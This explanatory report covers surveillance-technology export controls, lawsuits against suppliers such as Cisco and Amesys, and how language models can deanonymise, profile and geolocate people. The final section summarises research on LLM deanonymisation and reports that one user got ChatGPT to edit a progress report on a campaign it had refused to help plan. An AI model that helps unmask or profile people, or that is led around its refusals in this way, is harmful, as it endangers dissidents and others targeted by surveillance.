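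Webloc seems to fit the definition better than any of these. It analyses data from phones without their owners' knowledge, and its sellers promoted it for following people. But Cobwebs is Israeli and Penlink is American, so EU export law didn't apply when Hungary and Austria bought from them.

States also haven't settled when a customer's access to a program on the vendor's servers counts as an export, though the regulation covers software sent abroad electronically. Bromley and Maletta report that the EU is preparing common guidelines on such transfers, and they expect the guidelines to cover cloud computing.

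### Licences and refusals, 2015–22

Officials do refuse licences for products on the list. The table adds up the categories for which Bromley and Maletta found figures. The percentages show refusals as a share of all decisions reported for the year, except in 2022, when the EU published figures for applications instead of licences.

| Year | Licences granted | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
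| 2015 | 115 | No figure | – |
| 2016 | 139 | 17 | 11% |
| 2017 | 192 | 34 | 15% |
| 2018 | 160 | No figure | – |
| 2019 | 44 | 81 | 65% |
| 2020 | 37 | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 288 (applications) | 37 | 13% |

Refusal figures by category are available only for 2017. That year, member states refused 13 of 29 licences for intrusion software (45 per cent) and 20 of 188 for mobile interception equipment (11 per cent). This suggests that officials treated spyware as the greater risk, though the intrusion category may include tools for testing networks as well as police spyware.

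The yearly changes are harder to interpret. Buyers seem unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in 2019 and then so much safer by 2022. The states may have changed what they reported or how they counted it, and only 14 of them supplied data for 2022. The figures also leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

The rules also leave out many products. Exporters submitted only two export licence applications for forensic tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them. Bromley and Maletta suspect that some products fall below the control list's technical thresholds.

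### Human Rights Watch's requests to 27 governments

The EU's annual reports give totals for surveillance exports but don't show what a particular country received. Human Rights Watch therefore sent freedom-of-information requests to the licensing authorities of all 27 member states, asking for the data they had already given the Commission.

Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden sent documents. Eight authorities, two of them Belgian regions, replied that they had reported no such exports. The other 12 requests failed. France didn't answer, and the states that refused included Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among Europe's largest exporters of these products. The Netherlands refused to release figures even though a version was already on its ministry's website. Dutch and Slovenian officials asked the Commission how to respond and copied its suggested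 wording almost exactly.

The difficulty comes largely from a non-binding reporting rule that the Commission issued in January 2024. The Dual-Use Regulation calls for information "by types of items and by destinations". Under the Commission's rule, states are supposed to report the items and the destinations separately. If a country licensed one spyware system and one phone-unlocking tool, one for Canada and the other for Azerbaijan, the published tables would be the same whichever country got the spyware.

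Human Rights Watch could match products to destinations only where a state's data allowed it. Bulgaria listed the licences it granted as well as the applications, and its figures show that in 2022 it licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan, where researchers had already documented the government's use of such tools against journalists and activists. Poland received applications only for interception systems and refused none, so the products that went to Rwanda in 2023 must have been interception systems. Rwanda's authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

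These records are strong evidence about the licensing decisions, but they don't prove abuse. They name no companies, and the Polish data doesn't identify the end user. Human Rights Watch notes that Circles, an NSO affiliate, exports from Bulgaria, but found no evidence in the data that Circles supplied Azerbaijan.

Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the ministry had a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses" but wouldn't discuss the Azerbaijani exports, citing commercial secrecy. Poland's ministry said that several agencies had examined the risk of human-rights violations in Rwanda and found none. That is hard to accept given Rwanda's record with Pegasus, unless the Polish officials knew something reassuring about the end user, which they haven't said they did.

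The count left out tools made by the Swedish company MSAB that get past a phone's passcode and copy its contents. MSAB exported them to India every year from 2023, according to a commercial trade database. The Swedish authority explained that such tools may fall outside the definition because their makers didn't design them specially for covert surveillance. This reasoning is plausible, since the owner usually knows that the police have taken the phone, but the tools still let police read years of private messages. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used MSAB's tools against dissidents.

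The Commission defended its reporting rule to Human Rights Watch by saying that so few companies exported these items that detailed figures could identify the exporters. It also fears that publication would undercut refusals, because a supplier outside the EU could learn which customers European companies had turned away.

The second argument makes some sense for refusals but not for granted licences, since the European company can then make the sale. The first is stronger. Anyone who reads that Bulgaria exported interception equipment, for example, will think of Circles. But the regulation calls for these details. Britain and Switzerland already publish figures that let readers identify licences for surveillance tools, and the Swiss figures include refusals. The Commission would need to explain why the EU can't do the same.

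The regulation calls for a general evaluation from September 2026, and the Commission told Human Rights Watch that it would start as early as May. Human Rights Watch wants future reports to give the exporter, end user, destination and value for each application, along with the reasons for the decision. These details would let outsiders test claims like Poland's, but the EU would have to change the definition or the list to bring more cameras or plate readers under control.

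### The American rules

American export law has a separate category for crime-control equipment. Congress suspended licences for exporting it to China in February 1990, after the Tiananmen massacre. The category includes handcuffs and fingerprint equipment, but not servers, databases or ordinary cameras.

In 2020 the Commerce Department gave itself the power to consider human rights when reviewing a licence application for any item. The change did not expand the range of products that need a licence.

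The Entity List can fill that gap because it names customers, so selling them even ordinary products can require a licence. In October 2019 the department listed 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region, and the others included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The department added Tiandy in 2022.

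Listing a camera maker restricts only the American parts it can buy. To restrict American supplies to a police force that uses the cameras, officials have to list the force itself. Listing depends on their knowing whom to name, and the first Xinjiang listings came almost three years after the detention campaign began.

A rule based on the product would apply before anyone had documented abuse. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring licences for certain exports of face-recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". Bromley and Maletta's survey of September 2025 mentions the proposal but no final rule. The proposal would fit a product built to search crowds on live video better than the EU's definition does, because it wouldn't require the surveillance to be covert. A vendor of general matching software could still deny that its product was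 specially designed for crowds.

### Applying the rules to NtechLab's sale

If Rasadco had bought its face-recognition software from a German company in August 2019 instead of from NtechLab, the seller would probably have needed no licence. Face recognition wasn't on the control list, and the catch-all clause didn't take effect until September 2021. EU sanctions already banned exports to Iran of equipment for monitoring internet and telephone communications, but software that searches camera footage doesn't obviously fall under that ban.

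Under today's rules the German company would have to think harder:

1. It would find no entry for face recognition on the control list and turn to the catch-all clause.
2. It would ask whether covert surveillance was the software's main purpose. A function like FindFace's "interaction tracking" would suggest that it was, while a history as a social-media app would suggest the opposite.
3. It would look at the customer and see a start-up that planned to resell the software. Iran's human-rights record would be a warning sign, but the Revolutionary Guards would appear nowhere in the contract.
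4. It would have to decide whether all this amounted to knowledge of intended repression.

A cautious company would notify the authority at this point. One that wanted the sale could make a respectable legal case for staying silent.

The US embargo on Iran bans nearly all exports there, whatever the product, so an American company can usually tell whether a sale is allowed without arguing about what the product is for. But a ban by destination also blocks harmless sales, and governments are unlikely to impose one on a country with which they have normal relations, such as Uganda.

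NtechLab, however, was selling from Russia, so EU law, which governs exports from EU territory, didn't apply. American law can cover foreign products that contain American parts, and for Iran it generally does when controlled American content makes up more than a tenth of the product's value. The published accounts of FindFace mention no American or European components. Russian authorities could have stopped the sale, but NtechLab had links to the state defence corporation, and Russia had little reason to object.

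The remaining option was to sanction the company itself. Abdelilah and Métézeau date the EU sanctions to July 2023 and the US listing to December 2024. The table shows how many months passed between each of the main contracts and these measures.

| Contract | Months until EU sanctions | Months until US listing |
|---|---|---|
| NtechLab authorises Rasadco, August 2019 | 47 | 64 |
| Kama licenses FindFace to BPO, November 2020 | 32 | 49 |
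| BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin buy live identification, August 2021 | 23 | 40 |

The Iranian sale became public only in March 2026, so these delays don't show how slowly officials reacted to it. The EU listed NtechLab over human-rights violations inside Russia, so an earlier listing would have had to be based on the company's conduct there, or on the harassment that followed the launch of its app in 2016.

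If the EU and the United States had acted on those grounds before August 2019, NtechLab could have lost some of its Western customers and found American chips and software harder to buy. The company might then have developed its product more slowly, or hesitated to sign a contract that could make its situation worse. With less to lose elsewhere, it might equally have sought more business in countries like Iran. Sanctions also wouldn't have made the sale illegal in Russia.

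Once Rasadco had the software, earlier sanctions could have done even less. No foreign authority could recall the licences Kama sold. NtechLab could have withheld later improvements, but European and American sanctions could not force a Russian company to do so.

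## After the sale: lawsuits against suppliers and withdrawal of service

Once a police force has installed a product, export officials can't take it back. Victims can still sue the supplier or ask prosecutors to charge it, and the supplier can stop serving the customer. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court closed the main American route for such lawsuits when it ruled in a case against Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, had sued the company 15 years earlier.

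### The Golden Shield allegations

Justice Sonia Sotomayor sets out the plaintiffs' account in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). No court has tested that account, because Cisco asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage judges have to assume the allegations are true.

The Chinese authorities outlawed Falun Gong organisations in 1999 and wanted a system that could find followers through their internet use. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers couldn't build one, so the authorities invited American companies to submit designs. They chose Cisco in 2001. Its engineers in California then allegedly built a system that analysed patterns in Falun Gong members' internet traffic, picked out individual followers and passed the results to the authorities. Cisco later added video surveillance, which the authorities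 combined with face recognition to identify people at protests.

The plaintiffs linked the system to specific acts of torture. Their appeal brief, quoted in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026), describes officials torturing one man and confronting him with his emails and a Falun Gong website he had set up anonymously.

If the allegations are right, Cisco designed the system for persecution rather than selling a general product that was later repurposed. The complaint cites internal files describing Falun Gong members as "viruses" and trade-show brochures advertising Cisco's services as useful in the campaign against them. Cisco replied in 2011 that it sold the same standard equipment in China as everywhere else and didn't customise it for censorship or repression. In 2008, Wired reported on a 2002 Cisco presentation that listed combating Falun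 Gong among the Golden Shield's goals. Cisco said its employee was quoting Chinese officials.

Both descriptions could be partly true. A router is a standard product, but engineers design a police network for a particular customer. The Golden Shield also had other suppliers, including IBM. At trial, the plaintiffs would have had to show that Cisco's part of the system had helped the police find them, and much of the evidence is presumably in Chinese police files.

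### Fifteen years in court

The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over civil wrongs that violate international law. They accused Cisco of aiding and abetting seven violations, including torture, forced labour and forced disappearance. One plaintiff couldn't use the statute because he was a US citizen, so he sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

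A district court dismissed the case against Cisco in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it, ruling that international law recognised aiding and abetting clearly enough to support a lawsuit. Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part, arguing that a court couldn't hold Cisco liable without finding that China's Communist Party and Ministry of Public Security had broken international law. Such a finding, she said, could damage relations between the US and China.

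The Supreme Court had meanwhile narrowed the statute in three rulings, which are listed in *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case. In 2013 the Court required a connection with the United States. In 2018 it excluded foreign corporations, and in 2021 it ruled that general corporate activity in the United States wasn't a sufficient connection. After the 2018 ruling, nobody could use the statute against NtechLab, Huawei or Bosch, though it still mattered for American suppliers such as Cisco, IBM and Dell.

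### The ruling and the dissent

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for a majority of six. Her argument concerns the "cause of action", the legal right to sue over a particular wrong. The Alien Tort Statute gives courts the power to hear certain cases but creates no cause of action itself. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Court had nevertheless let judges recognise new ones, if the rule of international law was definite and widely accepted and if doing so was prudent. Barrett reasoned as follows:

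1. Creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, which is better placed than judges to weigh the costs.
2. Under the Court's recent decisions, judges must therefore hold back if they can find even one sound reason to think Congress might not want the remedy.
3. Lawsuits over abuses abroad always supply such a reason, because they can affect foreign policy. Congress has also provided its own remedy in the Torture Victim Protection Act.
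4. No new claim can ever pass the test, so courts can't create any. Without a right to sue over the violation, there is none to sue over helping with it.

The ruling left in place three claims known in the eighteenth century, covering piracy, the rights of ambassadors and safe conduct for travellers, but none of them is much use against a surveillance company.

Only Sotomayor dissented on the Torture Victim Protection Act. It allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, and the other eight justices agreed that this doesn't include someone who only helps the torturer. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her dissent on the older Alien Tort Statute. She argued that the statute doesn't mention the three surviving claims either, and that judges had drawn them from international law, so the majority had no good reason to rule out others. Cisco hadn't disputed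 that international law prohibits all seven violations, or that it recognises aiding and abetting.

Sotomayor wanted courts to weigh foreign policy concerns case by case. Congress and successive administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not filed a brief, although it had objected to an earlier suit against Chinese officials. This is a good answer to the claim that every such case endangers foreign relations, but it is less convincing about this one because the US government, which conducts those relations, supported Cisco.

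Cisco won on the question of who has the authority to create a right to sue. The justices didn't decide whether its products were standard or what its managers knew.

### What victims lost

Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort* (2026) concludes that the Cisco ruling largely ends corporate liability under the Alien Tort Statute, because almost every claim against a company had accused it of aiding someone else's abuse. The ruling also affects cases outside surveillance. In July, the military contractor CACI (2026) cited it in asking an appeals court to throw out a judgment against the company over the torture of detainees in Iraq.

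Plaintiffs had rarely won under the statute. A study that Sotomayor cites found 300 suits by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. But the risk of a trial led some companies to settle. Yahoo settled in 2007, after giving Chinese police information about dissidents' accounts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cisco Slams The Door on ATS, and Perhaps All Other, Implied Causes* (2026) welcomes the end of a choice between "lucrative settlements" and "devastating litigation", but the same change removes most of the victims' bargaining power.

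Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war-crimes issues who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, overstates the ruling's effect when he writes that the Court "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to assist repressive governments. Export controls and sanctions still apply, though they don't compensate anyone. He thinks victims could sue in state and foreign courts. In a state court, they could sue over ordinary wrongs such as assault or wrongful death, but they would still have to prove what the company knew, and time limits would probably rule out most claims from the Golden Shield's early years. Congress could also add aiding and abetting to the Torture Victim Protection Act, which would answer the majority's objection in cases of torture and killing.

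### The French cases against Amesys and Nexa

France allows criminal charges against a company for complicity in torture abroad, so victims who turn to French courts don't need a judge to create a right to sue. Such prosecutions can be slow, as the Amesys case shows. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* (2025), the French company signed a contract with Libya in 2007 for equipment to intercept and analyse communications. Two human-rights groups filed a complaint in October 2011.

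Prosecutors saw too little evidence to investigate, but a judge opened a case in 2012. Documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged in 2016 and reportedly showed that the services had used the equipment to track, arrest and torture opponents. Judges charged the company, two executives and two employees in 2021. In November 2022, an appeals court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but annulled those against the employees. As of April 2025, the judges had appointed a technical expert and nobody had gone on trial.

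A related case concerns Egypt. *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, by FIDH, one of the groups behind both complaints, treats Nexa Technologies as Amesys under a new name. Nexa says it is a separate company, founded in 2012, that bought Amesys's intellectual property and turned it into a product called Cerebro. The distinction matters in court because a company that buys a product doesn't automatically take on responsibility for the seller's earlier customers.

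Judges charged Nexa and four executives in 2021 over the sale of Cerebro to Egypt. AFP's *Charges dropped against French company over Egypt spyware* (2022) reported that an appeals court annulled the charges in December 2022 but let the investigation continue. Nexa Technologies (2024) says the court dropped the charges because Cerebro collected only metadata, such as which internet addresses were in contact, and because the sale went through French export control. Both points are relevant to what Nexa knew, but metadata can be enough to find a dissident, and an export licence mainly shows that officials didn't object.

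The investigators have since heard a key witness about the alleged targeting of Egyptian opponents, according to FIDH (2024). In May 2026 Human Rights Watch said the Libyan and Egyptian cases were ongoing and that the executives deny the charges. It didn't mention the 2022 annulment, which left the Egyptian case as an investigation without charges. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that no French criminal court has yet ruled on Nexa.

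### How much a supplier can switch off

A supplier can stop serving a customer without a court's permission, but it may have little service left to withdraw. If NtechLab refused updates to FindFace's Iranian buyers, for example, they would still have a working product under their unlimited licences.

The damage from losing updates depends on how quickly the product goes out of date. Face-recognition software goes out of date slowly, because the same version will compare faces as well next year as it does today. A plate reader needs updating only when the plates change. Spyware can stop working overnight if Apple or Google fixes the flaw it relies on. Internet-filtering software falls between these, because it has to recognise apps whose traffic keeps changing.

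The supplier of a hosted service can close an account immediately, and a government can order the supplier to close it. For example, a US directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?*. A customer that has copied its data can still move the data to another host.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

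In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the archive was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped the army prepare air strikes in Gaza and detain or blackmail people in the West Bank.

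Microsoft said in May that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports, it hired a law firm to conduct another review. Microsoft's terms forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. Its privacy commitments kept the reviewers from reading the customer's files, so they examined the company's own business records and found that the Israeli defence ministry had used Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands.

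On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that this evidence supported parts of The Guardian's reporting. The company had disabled some of a ministry unit's subscriptions, including those for cloud storage and AI services. It continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity.

By then the recordings had probably left Microsoft's servers. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to store them on Amazon Web Services. Transferring the archive, which held up to 8,000 terabytes, would take about a week at 100 gigabits a second. Microsoft took seven weeks to decide. It could have kept the data from leaving only by freezing the account before checking the story. If a cloud company did this after every newspaper accusation, it would sometimes cut off a hospital or a ministry that had done nothing wrong.

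The unit still lost its existing system, which engineers would have had to rebuild elsewhere. An Israeli security official told reporters that the withdrawal had done no operational damage. The official had an obvious motive to play down any damage, but a customer with a copy of its data and access to another large cloud provider could plausibly have recovered quickly.

### Sandvine

The Canadian company Sandvine sold equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic passing through a network to identify the app or website it belongs to. Phone companies use this to keep video calls smooth when the network is busy. An operator can also use it to block a news site or redirect one person's browser to a page that installs spyware. Citizen Lab reported in 2018 that Sandvine devices in Turkey and Egypt had been used for such redirection. Sandvine disputed the finding. In 2023,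 Citizen Lab linked a Sandvine device to attempts to infect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian opposition politician, with Predator spyware.

Sandvine's first prominent withdrawal was from Belarus. Bloomberg reported that the authorities had used Sandvine equipment, supplied through a Russian contractor, to block websites during the disputed election of August 2020. Sandvine ended the deal about five weeks after the vote. The machines were already in Belarus by then, although the company could stop supporting them.

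The US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024, saying that Egypt's government had used the company's products for mass web monitoring and censorship. That September, Sandvine announced that it was leaving 56 countries it considered undemocratic, 32 of which it had already left. The department removed it from the list in October. NSO has stayed on the list for five years, so the prospect of removal doesn't persuade every company to change. Sandvine had more to gain from changing its business, since it could still sell network management to ordinary phone companies in democracies.

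Some former customers of the Canadian company Sandvine could turn to other suppliers. Amnesty International found in 2025 that Pakistan had replaced a Sandvine-based web filter with a newer one from the Chinese company Geedge Networks. Leaked Geedge documents indicate that Geedge reused hardware Sandvine had left in the country.

### Speed, evidence and substitutes

| Case | Time to act | Evidence behind the action | What the customer could do |
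|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, United States | 15 years from lawsuit to final defeat, with no trial | None tested in court | Chinese companies learned to build similar systems |
| Amesys, France | Nearly 10 years from complaint to charges | Contracts, victims' testimony and Libyan security files | Gaddafi's government had fallen |
| Nexa, France | 3 years 7 months from complaint to charges, annulled 18 months later | Sale to Egypt and alleged use against opponents | Replaced the product around 2019, according to Nexa |
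| Microsoft, Israel | 50 days from publication to withdrawal | Microsoft's own business records | Reportedly moved its data within days |
| Sandvine, Belarus | About five weeks from the election | The company's internal inquiry | Keep the equipment without support |
| Sandvine, Egypt | About six years from Citizen Lab's first report to the US listing | US officials' assessment | Look for another supplier, as Pakistan did |

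Microsoft and Sandvine could act within weeks because a company needs to convince only itself before ending a contract, as long as the terms allow it. A court has to connect a particular product to a particular victim, and the police who committed the abuse usually hold the best evidence. The French judges made progress partly because Gaddafi's government fell and its files came out, which victims of a government still in power can't count on.

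Withdrawal works best before the customer has a replacement. IBM dropped Landasoft in 2014, but Landasoft soon had its own version of i2. Unit 8200 could choose from several large cloud companies. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google all refused the same customer, moving elsewhere would be much harder. But an agreement to refuse might raise competition-law problems, and a state can build its own data centres.

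A lawsuit that comes 15 years late can't protect the people the police were looking for, but the risk of being sued can change what a company's lawyers approve before a sale. WhatsApp could sue NSO because NSO had attacked WhatsApp's service, but most victims can't sue on that basis. After the Cisco ruling, American suppliers have less reason to fear lawsuits from the people their products help to harm. They are more likely to withdraw a service because of press coverage or employee protests, both of which Microsoft faced in 2025. That pressure depends on someone finding out who the customer is, and The Guardian learned about Unit 8200's archive from leaked documents and people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

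## What general-purpose AI models add to surveillance

Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian phone calls held up to 8,000 terabytes. At 64 kilobits per second, the ordinary rate for digital telephone audio, that is about 280 million hours of audio. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140,000 years to hear it all. Agencies can collect far more than their staff can listen to or read, so they have had to choose whom to follow. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can read, write and answer questions in ordinary language, weaken that limit.

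Most of the tools in earlier sections do one job, but a general-purpose model can do several. Developers sell these models or give them away mainly for office work and programming, so using one for surveillance almost always means repurposing it.

Researchers have measured how well models identify people. Evidence of actual use comes mainly from two sources. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a series of reports on accounts it has banned, including *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think-tank, examines Chinese procurement documents and official announcements.

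| Job | Whose work it replaces | Evidence of use by state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and repairing software | Programmers who build monitoring tools and connect databases | Users asked ChatGPT to help design such tools, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that any agency used them |
| Translating and summarising text | Linguists and analysts | A user with links to Chinese police claimed it, and China funds models for Uyghur and Tibetan |
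| Inferring traits or identity from writing | Investigators | Strong results in experiments, but only a few unsuccessful requests to ChatGPT |
| Searching video by description | Officers who watch recordings | A Shanghai procurement document asks for something more limited |
| Drafting reports | Clerks and junior officers | The same user had ChatGPT edit police status reports |

An ordinary video program finds only the kinds of object its developers trained it to find. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can take a request in plain words, such as "a man with a red rucksack getting into a white van". The Shanghai document that Ryan and colleagues describe asks for a fixed list of functions, including software to spot illegally parked cars and to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", neither of which requires a language model.

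### Putting names to anonymous writing

People who post under a false name still mention their jobs, home towns and old employers. An investigator can search for someone who fits all these clues, but because this can take hours, few people were worth the effort.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether a model could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked a model with web search to work out who each person was. It named 226 people correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

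These people weren't hiding, so they had probably revealed more than a careful dissident would. Lermen and colleagues accept that the 67 per cent may be too high for real anonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong names should be similar, because a cautious system can decline to answer when it has too little evidence.

That argument is weakest when an agency searches for people who mostly aren't in its database, since every name it gets for such an account is wrong. In another experiment, the researchers split people's Reddit histories in two and used their software to match the halves. They calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the software could find 9 per cent of the matches while getting nine out of ten names right. That would require it to name no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such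 accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate. If the software named one in 10,000 of them instead, about eleven of every twelve names it gave would be wrong.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a public web page. They removed people's names and blocked search results from the original Reddit forum. The five best of 15 set-ups identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Two of these used Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

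Many of the models' guesses were wrong, but their confidence ratings were a fairly good guide to which ones. For six set-ups, only 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked high-confidence. An agency could therefore easily ignore the doubtful names. Three open-weight models also identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. An agency could run such a model offline, so no search company would see its queries.

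Removing names from a text gives limited protection. Wen and Li masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of interviews that the models had identified. At least one model still identified 85 per cent of them. Telling the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent in their comparison of defences. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it during its search.

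Models can also identify people from data that isn't prose. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known test that matches anonymous Netflix film ratings to named people. With the fewest clues, models identified 79 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a conventional matching program. In other tests, the models sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone.

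### Traits, profiles and photographs

A model can also infer facts that a writer never states. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a blog post whose author complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The hook turn, an unusual traffic manoeuvre, suggests that she lives in Melbourne, and watching the series at that age suggests that she is in her late forties. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier system that extracted personal attributes from anonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. Pictures add more clues. Several models inferred a person's sex almost perfectly from the invented profiles in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) when they had images as well as text.

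An agency that knows a person's name can ask a model to compile a file on them. Chen and colleagues tried this on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, starting with only each person's name and employer.

| Who compiled the file | Facts per person | Share correct | Wrong facts per person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | About 7 | 21 minutes |
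| Their program with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | About 21 | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. It found six times as many facts as the experts did, but an officer reading the file would have no easy way to tell which seven were false. Academics leave an unusually full public record, so a shopkeeper's file would probably be much thinner.

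How accurately AI models locate photographs depends on the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. The best model placed 61 per cent of pictures resembling social-media posts within a kilometre of the right spot, but only 12 per cent of street views from around the world within 100 kilometres. About 85 per cent of the social-media pictures contained writing, such as a shop sign, which probably explains much of the difference. All these models are now old, and some could already do better on other pictures. *GeoShield* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 found the right street for 60 per cent of photos. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes o3 as far more accurate than non-experts on private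 photographs.

These abilities matter most for surveillance of people abroad. A government can collect an exile's public posts and pictures from anywhere, without exporting cameras or infecting the exile's phone with spyware.

### What OpenAI saw its users doing

The uses OpenAI has reported are much more ordinary than these experiments. In February 2025 it described users designing a social media monitoring tool that they said was for Chinese security forces. That October it reported another user, who wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe". The tool would supposedly search X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, on behalf of a government client.

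A third user, who probably had links to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when certain people were travelling. This resembles the Xinjiang platform, except that the proposal did not define "high-risk".

These users mostly wanted documents and designs, and OpenAI says they typically didn't use ChatGPT to do the monitoring. OpenAI couldn't confirm that any Chinese agency had used the probe or the Uyghur warning system. The users seemed to be individuals using ChatGPT on their own rather than institutions adopting it. Two other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which didn't answer either question.

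OpenAI can observe only its own service, so its cases are weak evidence of how common such work is elsewhere. It also has an interest in the subject, because it uses the bans to support its argument for "democratic AI", which it has made to the US government. But the cases do little for its product's reputation, and the company discloses what it couldn't verify.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

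OpenAI then found posts with the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, though its models didn't seem to have written them. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and none of the videos had more than four views. The refusal denied the operators some help with planning, but they had enough staff and other tools to go ahead.

The status reports describe a large workforce, with 300 operators in the user's province alone. They also mention experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, running on local machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If it is true, ChatGPT handled some of the paperwork while other models did the monitoring and profiling on local machines, where no American company could see it.

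Some of the reported operations crossed borders. According to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. The user also said operators spread a fake obituary of another dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported on such an obituary in 2023, which makes this claim more credible. Neither tactic requires AI, but a model could help operators find more targets and write to them in good English.

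### Models in police stations, courts and prisons

Chinese agencies have also adopted models openly. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a data system that supports both city services and policing. According to Ryan and colleagues, many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its new platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of inmates from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. Chinese police once bought i2 for this kind of work, known as link analysis. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so these agencies didn't need a reseller like Landasoft to get the model.

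Such announcements are good evidence that officials want to be seen using AI, but they don't show how much the systems do. A bureau that had only given its staff a chatbot could truthfully announce that it had "integrated" DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city surveillance is at a fairly early stage. They have firmer evidence about the Chinese company iFlyTek, whose Spark model was in use at 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, by October 2024.

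Language still limits what these models can monitor. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, because the languages have too few speakers to attract much private investment. To close the gap, the Chinese state is funding a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that is developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory lists monitoring online opinion among its research aims, and it also wants to cover countries along the Belt and Road. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, so the state could use a good Uyghur model to monitor what exiles write as well as what people write in Xinjiang. The laboratory's aims are on its website, but Ryan and colleagues don't document any use of its system abroad.

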